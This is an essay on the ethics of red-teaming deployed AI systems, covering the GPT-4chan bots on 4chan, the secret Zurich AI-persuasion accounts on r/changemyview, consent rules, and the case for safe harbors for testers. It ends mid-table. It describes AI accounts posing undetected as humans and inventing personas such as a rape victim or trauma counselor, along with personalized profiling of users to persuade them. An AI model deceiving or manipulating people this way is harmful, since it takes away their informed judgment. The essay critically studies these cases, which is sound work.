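# Ethical limits on red-teaming deployed AI systems, and the case for studying what harmful models can do

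## What red-teaming is, and the GPT-4chan case

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. A tester might try to get a chatbot to write a blackmail letter, or an image generator to fake a photograph of a politician under arrest. If the attempt works, people learn what the system can do and may be able to repair it. AI companies red-team their own products, and governments have asked them to. People with no tie to any company also do it, sometimes without permission.

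### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces red-teaming to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, military war games, and the "tiger teams" that checked whether aerospace vehicles were reliable. In each case, someone was authorized to question the plan. A red team may build the best argument for a rival interpretation of the evidence, act out an attack, or suppose that the plan has already failed and work back to the causes. It may also probe the real system for weak points, which is most of what AI red-teamers do.

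Red-teaming got its present form from computer security. In the 1980s governments and the press treated hackers as criminals. By the late 1990s some hackers were publishing the security flaws they found to push companies to fix them, and in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify about security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported bugs. Security professionals still distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, in which a tester measures the risks in the exposed parts of one target. A red team also examines the people and procedures around the system. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job "was not to attack models" but to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment.

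Red-teaming for chatbots uses a narrower set of methods than earlier red-teaming but looks for a wider range of problems. Most AI red-teaming now consists of typing prompts, by hand or by program, and adapting them to the responses. Besides break-ins, testers look for bias, false statements and hateful text that an ordinary user might meet with no attacker involved. Some security specialists object that looking for such problems is not red-teaming at all. The Biden administration took the wider view in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." and counted discriminatory output among the flaws. It added that such testing often happens in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Much of the ethical argument concerns tests that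 lack one or both of those conditions.

### Who tests, and when

The developer's own staff can see inside the system and fix the problems they find, but their findings may reflect badly on their employer's product. Invited outsiders bring knowledge the staff lack, such as expertise in chemistry or a language few of the staff speak. The developer chooses these outsiders, decides what they can see, and may limit what they publish. Third-party testers, such as a student who probes a public chatbot from an ordinary account, are neither employed nor contracted by the developer. They choose their own questions but may lose their accounts for asking them.

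Timing matters as much. Before deployment, a developer can still change the system or hold it back, and a careless test is unlikely to reach the public. Outsiders usually need an invitation to test at this stage. A deployed system is one that people outside its developer already use or encounter, such as the assistant on a shop's website. Testing it shows how the whole product behaves, including its filters and account rules, but a careless test could now reach customers, and attackers could already be using any flaw a tester finds. Singh and colleagues complain that public red-teaming events come too late, because they let the public judge finished systems but give it no say in how companies build them.

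The debate has borrowed the rest of its vocabulary from security, medicine and policy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training, filters and account rules meant to stop a model from helping with harm | A chatbot declines to write a scam letter, and the company closes the account of a customer who keeps asking |
| Misuse | Use of an AI system by a person who intends harm | A fraudster has a chatbot write fake bank emails |
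| Harmful model | A model that someone has trained or altered to produce harmful output, or that runs with its safeguards off | A model that its maker trained to write racial abuse |
| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so that nobody can recall it | A model on a public website, with copies on a thousand private computers |
| Flaw | Any fault in an AI system that can cause harm, including faults that are not security holes | A hiring tool ranks women lower, though nobody has broken into it |
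| Bystander | A person or organization affected by a test without having agreed to take part | A shopkeeper packs an order that a test program placed |
| Informed consent | Agreement to take part, from someone who knows what will happen and what the risks are | A volunteer reads a warning about abusive text and then signs |
| Safe harbor | A promise or law that protects good-faith testers who keep to stated rules from lawsuits or account bans | A company pledges not to sue researchers who follow its reporting rules |
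| Elicitation | The effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do | Testers give the model a search tool and ten attempts, instead of one bare question |
| Uplift | How much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had | Novices finish six tasks of ten with a chatbot and four with a search engine |
| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already allow | A model that repeats a library book adds little |
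| Coordinated disclosure | Telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed time | A tester writes to the developer in March and publishes in June |
| Attack success rate | The share of adversarial attempts that produce the harmful result | Twelve harmful answers in 200 attempts make 6% |

### GPT-4chan, June 2022

Most of these terms apply to the GPT-4chan case of 2022. Vee (2022) writes in *Automated Trolling* that its creator presented himself as "a kind of red-teamer", someone who deliberately produces malicious output to find a system's weaknesses. The project was not red-teaming in the ordinary sense, since nobody attacked a company's product.

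Yannic Kilcher is a Swiss machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube. He took GPT-J, an open-weight language model (a program that predicts which words come next), and trained it further on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" section of the anonymous message board 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist talk is normal. Other researchers had already published the collection for the study of 4chan. It held 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to Mellor (2022), *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in The Gradient (2022) that the work took Kilcher about three months. Kilcher first planned to write a paper on the bots as a sort of Turing test, a trial of whether people can tell a machine from a person, but he dropped it.

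He then let the model post on /pol/ through nine or ten bots (accounts of the number differ). In the first 24 hours they posted about 15,000 messages, by Kilcher's count more than a tenth of that day's posts on the board. The messages did not disclose that a bot had written them. Users noticed a poster, apparently in the Seychelles, posting in many threads, and argued over whether it was a machine, a government agent or a whole team. Blank messages gave the bots away. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no words, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture. Kilcher adjusted the bots and ran them again. The total passed 30,000 posts, and after he withdrew the bots, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

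On June 3 Kilcher published a video about this. He also set up a website where anyone could talk to the model, released the code for running it on a server, and posted the model itself on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He withheld the code for the bots. He warned in the model's documentation of racist and sexist output and strongly recommended against real-world use without strict limits.

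Kilcher had written to Hugging Face a few weeks beforehand, and its staff had not asked him to wait. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that the company had no content policy that covered the case, so it made one up over several days. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model could stay if the warnings were clear and the button for trying it in the browser was off. Staff then rushed out a feature for restricting access, and soon afterward disabled access altogether. By that time people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had put copies on other sites.

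On June 21 two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement for AI researchers to sign. Liang and Reich (2022) conceded that the field had no agreed norms for developing and deploying such models, but said its members must still condemn clearly irresponsible practice. They could imagine "a reasonable case for training a language model on toxic speech", for instance to detect it. But they saw nothing reasonable in posting over 30,000 messages that imitated hateful users, with no sign that a machine had written them, and wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". By July 5 the statement had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the study that had released the 4chan posts.

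Kilcher built a harmful model, used it on people, and released it publicly. In much of the dispute, people treated these three acts as one, though hardly anyone felt the same about all of them.

### Building the model

Building the model drew the fewest objections. In *Decision to Post*, the first discussion thread on the model's page, KCramer found it understandable to train on 4chan data and measure the result. In the same thread, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian doctor and AI safety researcher who became Kilcher's most prominent critic, saw "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Delangue wrote that he did not support the training but thought the field could learn from seeing what such a model did. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), Kilcher said that if he had to criticize himself, it would mostly be for starting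 the project at all, since he could have spent the time on something better for the community.

Building GPT-4chan raises the question of which harmful models are worth making for what they teach. In its case, the answer depends largely on one test score. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that tempt a model into repeating popular errors. One of them is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest produced a true but unhelpful remark about mirrors being pieces of glass. Across the model families tested, the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating what people write.

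Kilcher found that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher on this benchmark than GPT-J or GPT-3. He said in the video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Vee, who teaches at the University of Pittsburgh, concluded instead that the benchmark is a poor measure of truthfulness, because such a toxic model beat milder ones on it. Vee considered Kilcher's demonstration of this "a legitimate contribution to AI research".

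Kurenkov, in The Gradient, doubted that the score meant much. On the multiple-choice form of the test, GPT-4chan got 22.5%, and blind guessing gets 22.6%. GPT-J and GPT-3 do worse than guessing because the wrong answers are errors they have learned. A model that loses some of those errors during further training scores closer to chance, and Kurenkov expected that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more. GPT-4chan also did better on the form in which the model writes its own answers. But a written answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an irrelevant reply passes, and the automatic judge that graded the answers had probably not been trained on text like 4chan's.

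Kurenkov is right that the score shows almost nothing about GPT-4chan. A weaker version of Vee's point about the benchmark still holds, because Kilcher provided a vivid example of a limit that Lin and colleagues had already described. They had written that a model answering "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by their definition, so they graded informativeness separately. Kurenkov also complained that he knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result as a criticism of the benchmark, but Kilcher had told a reporter for Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that his evaluations "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks".

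The multiple-choice form did have a serious fault, but a different one. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. This requires seeing all the options together, whereas the original method scored each answer separately. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, replaced the format with a choice between two answers. They found little sign that models had been exploiting the fault, and by then the most capable models often scored highest. Surface clues seem to persist even in the two-answer form, for which *Judging by the Cover* offers a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs.

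### Letting it loose on people

Nearly all the critics condemned the posting. Oakden-Rayner wrote that no ethics board would approve an experiment that exposed teenagers to generated hate without their knowledge or consent, on a site with known risks of radicalization. Delangue called it "pretty bad and inappropriate". Vee had little sympathy for the regulars of /pol/, who were sent the sort of language they produce, but still considered the deception a clear breach of the research ethics that university review boards enforce. No such board had any authority over Kilcher, who worked alone with free tools. Vee also wondered whom the Stanford statement could bind, since a few hundred people with credentials had addressed it to thousands, perhaps millions, who have no credentials and don't need them to do such work.

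Kilcher answered that he was a YouTuber and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said that visitors to /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that his bots were milder than most of what was posted around them. He had limited how long they ran. He complained to Vice that he had heard of "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". His critics rejected this defense, arguing that the harm was foreseeable.

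Neither side measured how the posts affected their readers, although Kilcher had logged the exchanges and offered the logs to researchers. The share of hateful posts is also a guess, based on too few trials to be reliable. KCramer gave the model harmless text four times, got something vile three times, and reasoned that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 messages were toxic.

The issue is which people a test may affect. The regulars of /pol/ are the least sympathetic candidates for protection, but the bots' readers may also have included minors and members of the groups under attack. In *Conditions for availability*, another thread on the model's page, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, told Hugging Face that he would accept whatever terms it set but was worried by a rule against all experiments with humans.

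### Releasing the model

Vee describes the Stanford statement as a censure of the release, but the statement is almost entirely about the posting. Oakden-Rayner was mainly concerned about free access to the model and looked to medicine for a remedy. Researchers who want sensitive patient data commonly have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and for at least one well-known collection they must first pass a course in research ethics.

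Kilcher defended releasing GPT-4chan on the grounds that others should be able to reproduce his results and that the model added no danger of its own. He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. The hard part of his stunt was the bot code, he said, and he had withheld it. Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, also focused on marginal risk. He argued that the release saved people who can program but know little about AI the trouble of training such a model themselves. Kilcher granted that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. They disagreed about how much risk the release added, and neither had a figure for it. Kurenkov was sure that not all of the 1,400 downloads were by academics who wanted the model for research, which is plausible, but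 he gave no evidence of who the downloaders were.

The maker of a harmful model has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kurenkov noted that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the model, as he did with his logs, and that earlier studies had trained hate speech generators and published their methods without releasing the generators. Hugging Face also looked for a compromise. In the thread that ykilcher had opened, its staff explained that they saw the research interest but could find no license or access rule that would hold users to research, so they were blocking the model indefinitely. The block did not affect copies that people had already made.

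## The view that a test must not reach people who have not agreed to it

Most of GPT-4chan's critics could accept the model and still condemn the posting. They judged the posting by a standard that medicine and psychology had set decades earlier, which is that nobody should experiment on people who have not agreed to take part. On this view, the standard applies even when the experimenter wants to learn about the machine rather than the people. If a test requires strangers to read a machine's messages, they are part of the experiment, and the tester should let them choose whether to take part.

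### What the rules require

The American rules grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors watched syphilis run its course in poor Black men in rural Alabama and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the research. After the press exposed the study, Congress created a commission in 1974 to identify the principles that should govern experiments on people. *The Belmont Report*, which the commission published in 1979, names three. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and getting the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and rules out choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

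Informed consent follows from respect for persons. The subject must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. The commissioners knew that full information can ruin an experiment, so they let researchers withhold some of it on three conditions: the study needs the secrecy, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and the researchers plan to tell the subjects afterward where appropriate. They also warned against confusing disclosure that would invalidate the research with disclosure that would "simply inconvenience the investigator". They thought it would often be enough to tell volunteers that some features of the study would stay secret until the end.

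A federal regulation known as the Common Rule gives these principles legal force. Under it, an institutional review board, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. The current text appears in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), HHS being the Department of Health and Human Services. A board may waive consent only if it finds and records that

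- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- if it uses private information that identifies people, anonymous information would not practicably do instead;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will learn more afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed to take part can be exempt from the regulation's requirements, but an experiment that deceives participants about its nature or purpose can be exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be misled.

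The Belmont commissioners had in mind a researcher who deals directly with the subject. In computing research, the object of study may be a program, and the people at risk may be anyone connected to it. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012), funded by the Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to this setting and added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Its most useful change was to base the need for ethical review on whether an activity has "human-harming potential", not only on whether it involves human subjects. It also extended researchers' duty of respect to include bystanders.

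They did not expect researchers to ask every bystander. Nobody can get consent from the millions of people whose traffic crosses a major internet link, or from the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. In such cases the company that runs the network or platform may be able to consent on its customers' behalf. A board may also require the researchers to notify people afterward and destroy their data on request.

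The founding texts of research ethics allow some studies to reach people without their consent. In an interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described how a committee applies these principles. She would check that the risk is low, that no other method could answer the question, that the knowledge is worth having, and that participants will hear about the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. When the research takes place inside a community, she would also require permission from whoever looks after it. That rule began with rural communities and applies equally to schools.

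### Who the rules leave out

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that tests a chatbot on the public with its own money, or a hobbyist like Kilcher. In 2014 it emerged that Facebook had altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users to see whether happier or gloomier posts affected their mood. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, recall the argument at the time that the experiment complied with the company's data policy. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had published the study, noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

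The definition of a human subject leaves a less obvious gap. A subject is a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information, either by interacting with the person and using the resulting information, or by handling private information that identifies the person. Suppose a tester runs a bot on a forum and records only what the bot writes, to count the hateful messages. Thousands of people may read its posts, but the tester obtains no information about them, so on the wording of the rule the test has no human subjects. If the tester also saved and studied the replies, the people who wrote them would become subjects. A tester who doesn't study the readers therefore has fewer duties toward them than one who checks how they react.

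Under the Common Rule, review boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board reviewing a study of AI manipulation would consider the people in the study, but not the possibility that the published method might help a manipulator. Dittrich and colleagues do include criminals who read research papers among the parties to consider. They addressed their guidance to corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, but recommended no way of enforcing it.

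No one knows how much testing goes on in these gaps. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) thought it likely that companies are running many more unethical AI experiments on the public, with even less oversight than scientists have. The group gave no count, and could hardly have had one, since its complaint is that companies need not disclose such experiments. It wants regulators to support disclosure. People who hold the view believe a tester owes a stranger the same duties whether or not the law applies, so someone deceived by a hobbyist is in the same position as someone deceived by a professor.

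### "Nobody was hurt" and "anyone could do it"

Testers who skip consent often defend themselves by pointing out that no harm has come to light. Kilcher said this about his bots. A team that secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit in 2024 and 2025 similarly argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

This defense proves little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose bots publish 30,000 posts, 50 people read each one, and the post seriously harms one reader in 100,000, for instance by deepening the despair of someone already in crisis. If every reader is a different person, the posts reach 30,000 × 50 = 1,500,000 people and seriously harm 1,500,000 ÷ 100,000 = 15 of them. Nobody has measured the true rate of harm for any such test.

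Nobody could identify the 15, because they did not know that a bot had written to them, they read many other things that week, and some people in their situation would have been harmed anyway. A follow-up survey would probably miss them too. If one reader in 100,000 is harmed, a survey of 1,000 readers has a 99% chance of including no victim. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, researchers would have to check about 300,000 readers and find no victims.

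A lower assumed rate would weaken the critics' case. At one in 10 million, the expected number of victims falls to 0.15, and the posts would most likely hurt nobody. GPT-4chan's critics had no better data on the rate than Kilcher had. But a tester would hear of no victims whether there were 15 or none, so hearing of none is not evidence of safety. The tester therefore needs some reason in advance to think the risk is small. The Common Rule similarly requires a board to find that the risk is minimal before it waives consent.

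The other common defense is that other people could do the same thing. Kilcher defended the release of his model this way, and the argument may be sound for a release, where the marginal risk is what matters. It is much weaker as a defense of sending messages. A reader of /pol/ who saw 20 abusive posts from people and five from bots saw 25 in total, even if other programmers could have sent the same five. The defense would work only if someone else would have sent that reader those five posts anyway.

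A more careful version of the argument has some support in the rules. If minimal risk is the risk of daily life, and daily life on a forum already includes bots and insults, then a few more may not exceed it. Dittrich and colleagues likewise wanted boards to judge risks against what people experience in their normal use of technology. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* guessed that the Reddit team might have won approval by showing that the forum was already full of automated manipulation. But minimal risk is only one of the five conditions for waiving consent. Even on a forum full of bots and insults, another method might answer the question, and the members still have rights. Another commenter, who moderates other sites, did not want outsiders deciding that a community is so rotten that they can ignore its rules.

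### Wronging people without harming them

Many who hold this view also believe that deceiving people into an experiment wrongs them even if it leaves them no worse off.

A woman might post an opinion about the law on sexual assault, read a reply in which a man describes his own abuse, and change her mind, never learning that a program invented the man and his story. She feels no distress and may even hold a better opinion than before, so someone looking only for harm would find none. But she gave the reply weight because she took it as testimony, and someone else had chosen the evidence she would reason from, for purposes she knew nothing about. The Belmont Report treats withholding information that a person needs for a considered judgment as a lack of respect for that person, unless there are compelling reasons for it.

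Anyone who counts only harm also has trouble explaining why researchers should debrief the people they deceive. People tend to become upset when they learn they were deceived, so if only their distress mattered, it would often be kinder not to tell them. Dittrich and colleagues describe how a researcher might use this argument in a study of phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The subjects might suffer more from learning that scientists had fooled them than from the fraud itself. Dittrich and colleagues left it to the review board to weigh a request to skip debriefing on these grounds. But debriefing is normally required, and that requirement makes most sense if people are entitled to know what researchers have done to them.

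The claim is not absolute, since Belmont's commissioners accepted that compelling reasons can justify withholding information. People can also give permission without learning the secret. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that citizens can agree to secret war plans in general without seeing or approving any particular plan. The moderator who commented on Retraction Watch's report applied this to forums, suggesting that researchers could ask members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, without saying when or by whom. The moderator expected most members to refuse, but thought this was never an acceptable reason for not asking.

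### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a volunteer-moderated Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to find out how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they treated the result as evidence about misuse, warning that malicious actors could use the same methods to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. They urged platforms to build defenses.

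The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first predicted the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas wrote in the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model selected the best, and a researcher checked comments for harmful content.

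The comments that passed this check caused much of the later anger. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who asked whether chatbots have better ethics than universities.

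The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which reduced the number to 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized replies did better than those of about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for how quickly the accounts had responded.

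More than half the sample is missing, which could bias the result if authors who disliked an exchange were more likely to delete their posts. If none of the 583 missing posts would have led to a delta, and the three groups were about the same size, a rough estimate of the overall rate for the AI accounts falls from about 15% to just under 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The deletions alone probably do not explain the result.

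The comparison with human commenters is a bigger problem. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who dashed off a line or two, while every AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The AI accounts could also invent any life story that suited the argument, which an honest commenter cannot do. Most of the human commenters were presumably telling the truth, so the experiment cannot show how much of the AI's success came from skill and how much from lying. Alpert and Adams add that the team did not control for trolls, the forum's reward system or other bots, so some of the persuaded authors may have been bots. Users also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and the team did not check later whether anyone's new opinion had lasted.

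Personalization, the most intrusive part of the experiment, involved profiling strangers and made no detectable difference, though the researchers could not have known this beforehand. They also reported that users never raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments, but Reddit's own systems detected some of the accounts. By Alpert and Adams' count, the company removed 21 of the 34, and the researchers' first message to the moderators already listed accounts that Reddit had taken down.

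The university's ethics committee considered the project in April 2024 as one of four planned studies and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions are not legally binding, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed the advice. According to the moderators, the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. A board acting under the Common Rule could have refused approval, or suspended the study once it departed from the plan.

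Responsibility for the study is still disputed. The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved it. The university answered that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers alone were responsible. It had nevertheless investigated the complaint and given the principal investigator a formal warning.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the topic made the study necessary. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that the insights were important and the risks minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On April 26 the moderators told the whole forum. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University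 of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized more fully and decided not to publish, and the university's committee promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before an experiment starts.

The finding of minimal risk is hard to defend. Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that she might not have foreseen such a persona had she reviewed the proposal, but she would still have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data. The experiment was far smaller than GPT-4chan. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which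 would mean about one person seriously harmed under the illustrative assumptions used earlier. Those assumptions may not apply here, though, because each comment answered a particular person who had asked to be persuaded.

Some of the damage was to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, wondered whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. The moderators also feared that publication would reward the team and encourage others to do the same. They held that even a well-designed experiment of this kind would be unethical. The decision not to publish gave them only part of what they wanted, because copies of the draft had already spread. People could still cite its striking percentages, but the full study never received the scrutiny that publication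 would have brought.

### What a study with consent can find out

The researchers' best argument was that earlier studies of AI persuasion had mostly relied on paid volunteers who knew someone was observing them. Such people may read more carefully than usual, be more on their guard, or try to please the experimenter. A propagandist's target has not agreed to take part and does not expect a trick. If the two groups respond differently, laboratory studies could misjudge the danger and lead society to prepare for the wrong threat.

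Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, Irish psychologists quoted by Swissinfo, accept part of this. They wrote that some research on misinformation would be impossible without deception, because participants who expect misleading material may behave differently. But they described a milder form of deception, in which researchers can tell people that they are in a study of how they consume news and reveal only at the end that it was about fake news. These participants have agreed to be in an experiment, though they do not know its exact purpose.

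OpenAI tested persuasion using the same forum's material without sending its members anything. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (2025) describes how the company took existing posts and human replies from r/changemyview, had its models write replies to the same posts, and asked recruited evaluators to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A reply from one of its stronger models had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being more persuasive than a human one. The forum's members had not agreed to this use of their words either, though OpenAI has a licensing agreement with Reddit, and the Common Rule exempts research that reuses publicly available information. The moderators, who cited OpenAI's design as the more ethical one, distinguish between observing what members have written and actively manipulating them.

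Other experiments have measured changes of opinion rather than ratings of arguments, again with people who had agreed to take part. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or the model. Some opponents received details that participants had supplied about themselves, such as age, gender and politics. With those details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant toward its side.

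*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined the Zurich team's subject, what makes AI persuasive, with about 160 times as many observations. The study involved almost 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalization had only a small effect. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use particular strategies raised it by as much as 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

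Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not protect people from persuasion either. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, told participants in the United States, Canada and Poland that they would be talking to an AI. The AI still moved likely Trump voters about four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and shifted opposition voters in the other two countries by about ten.

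Consent also makes it possible to contact people again. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still there two months later. *Science*, which published the experiment, has since flagged inconsistencies between the manuscript and the published analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers' reanalysis still gave results of the same direction and size.

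None of these designs reproduces what happens on an open forum. The volunteers were paid to concentrate, while a forum user can scroll past a comment or read ten competing ones, which would make the laboratory results too high. If volunteers are more suspicious than ordinary readers, the results would be too low. People who sign up for studies may also differ from those who never would. A study whose participants all know they are talking to an AI cannot show whether a crowd, or a platform's filters, would notice an AI posing as a person.

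The Zurich team was right that this gap exists, but its experiment did not measure it. Deltas on a forum cannot be compared with points on an opinion scale, so nobody can tell from the two kinds of study whether laboratory results are too high or too low. Researchers would need to use the same measure in both settings to find out.

A field experiment with consent could come closer. Researchers could recruit forum users who agree that some of the replies they receive over the next few months may come from undisclosed AI. Afterward, the researchers would tell them which ones did. The Common Rule already provides for subjects who agree in advance to be misled. After several weeks, most participants would probably think less about whether a reply came from AI. Other people would read the same threads without having agreed, so the experiment would need a closed forum, or a community whose moderators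 and members had accepted it. The moderator who commented on Retraction Watch's report considered a purpose-built forum with permissive rules, but doubted that enough people would come.

The moderators of r/changemyview have taken part in other studies and told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They also made clear that they would have refused this study. If a forum refuses, nobody can properly study how well undisclosed AI persuades its members, and people who hold this view accept that limit.

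## The view that outsiders may test deployed systems without permission

A forum that turns down an experiment is protecting its members, whereas a company that forbids tests of its chatbot may be protecting its customers but may also be protecting itself from bad publicity and lawsuits. Some researchers therefore hold that outsiders should not need a developer's permission to test a system that the public already uses. They can still insist on consent from bystanders. A researcher who prompts a chatbot from her own account and keeps the answers to herself has experimented on nobody, and the company is the only party that has not agreed to the test.

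*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for this view. One of its 23 authors, Percy Liang, had helped write the Stanford statement against Kilcher two years earlier.

### The case for testing uninvited

ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users a week. A flaw in a system so widely used can hurt many people before the developer's staff notice it. Longpre and colleagues doubted that a company's own safety team could be large or varied enough to represent all its users. Outsiders had already found flaws in released systems, for example in how those systems handled less widely spoken languages.

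Outside testers who need a developer's permission depend on its goodwill, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on it. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application to its access programs, and some developers never told applicants they had been turned down. Longpre and colleagues pointed to the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks its own auditor.

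Everyone else tests under the terms of service. A rule against generating hateful text, written to stop trolls, also stops a researcher who wants to count how often a model produces it. The developer can close her account without giving a reason, and if her other projects depend on the same account, she may lose more than the test was worth.

Social media platforms had similarly used their terms to keep out academics and journalists researching them. AI developers have even more control. Anyone can read public posts, but nobody outside the company can read other people's conversations with a chatbot, and most prominent models require an account.

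### What the rules were at seven developers

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024. All seven had rules on acceptable use, but their promises to testers varied.

| Developer | Protection offered to outside testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | Yes |
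| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | Yes | No |
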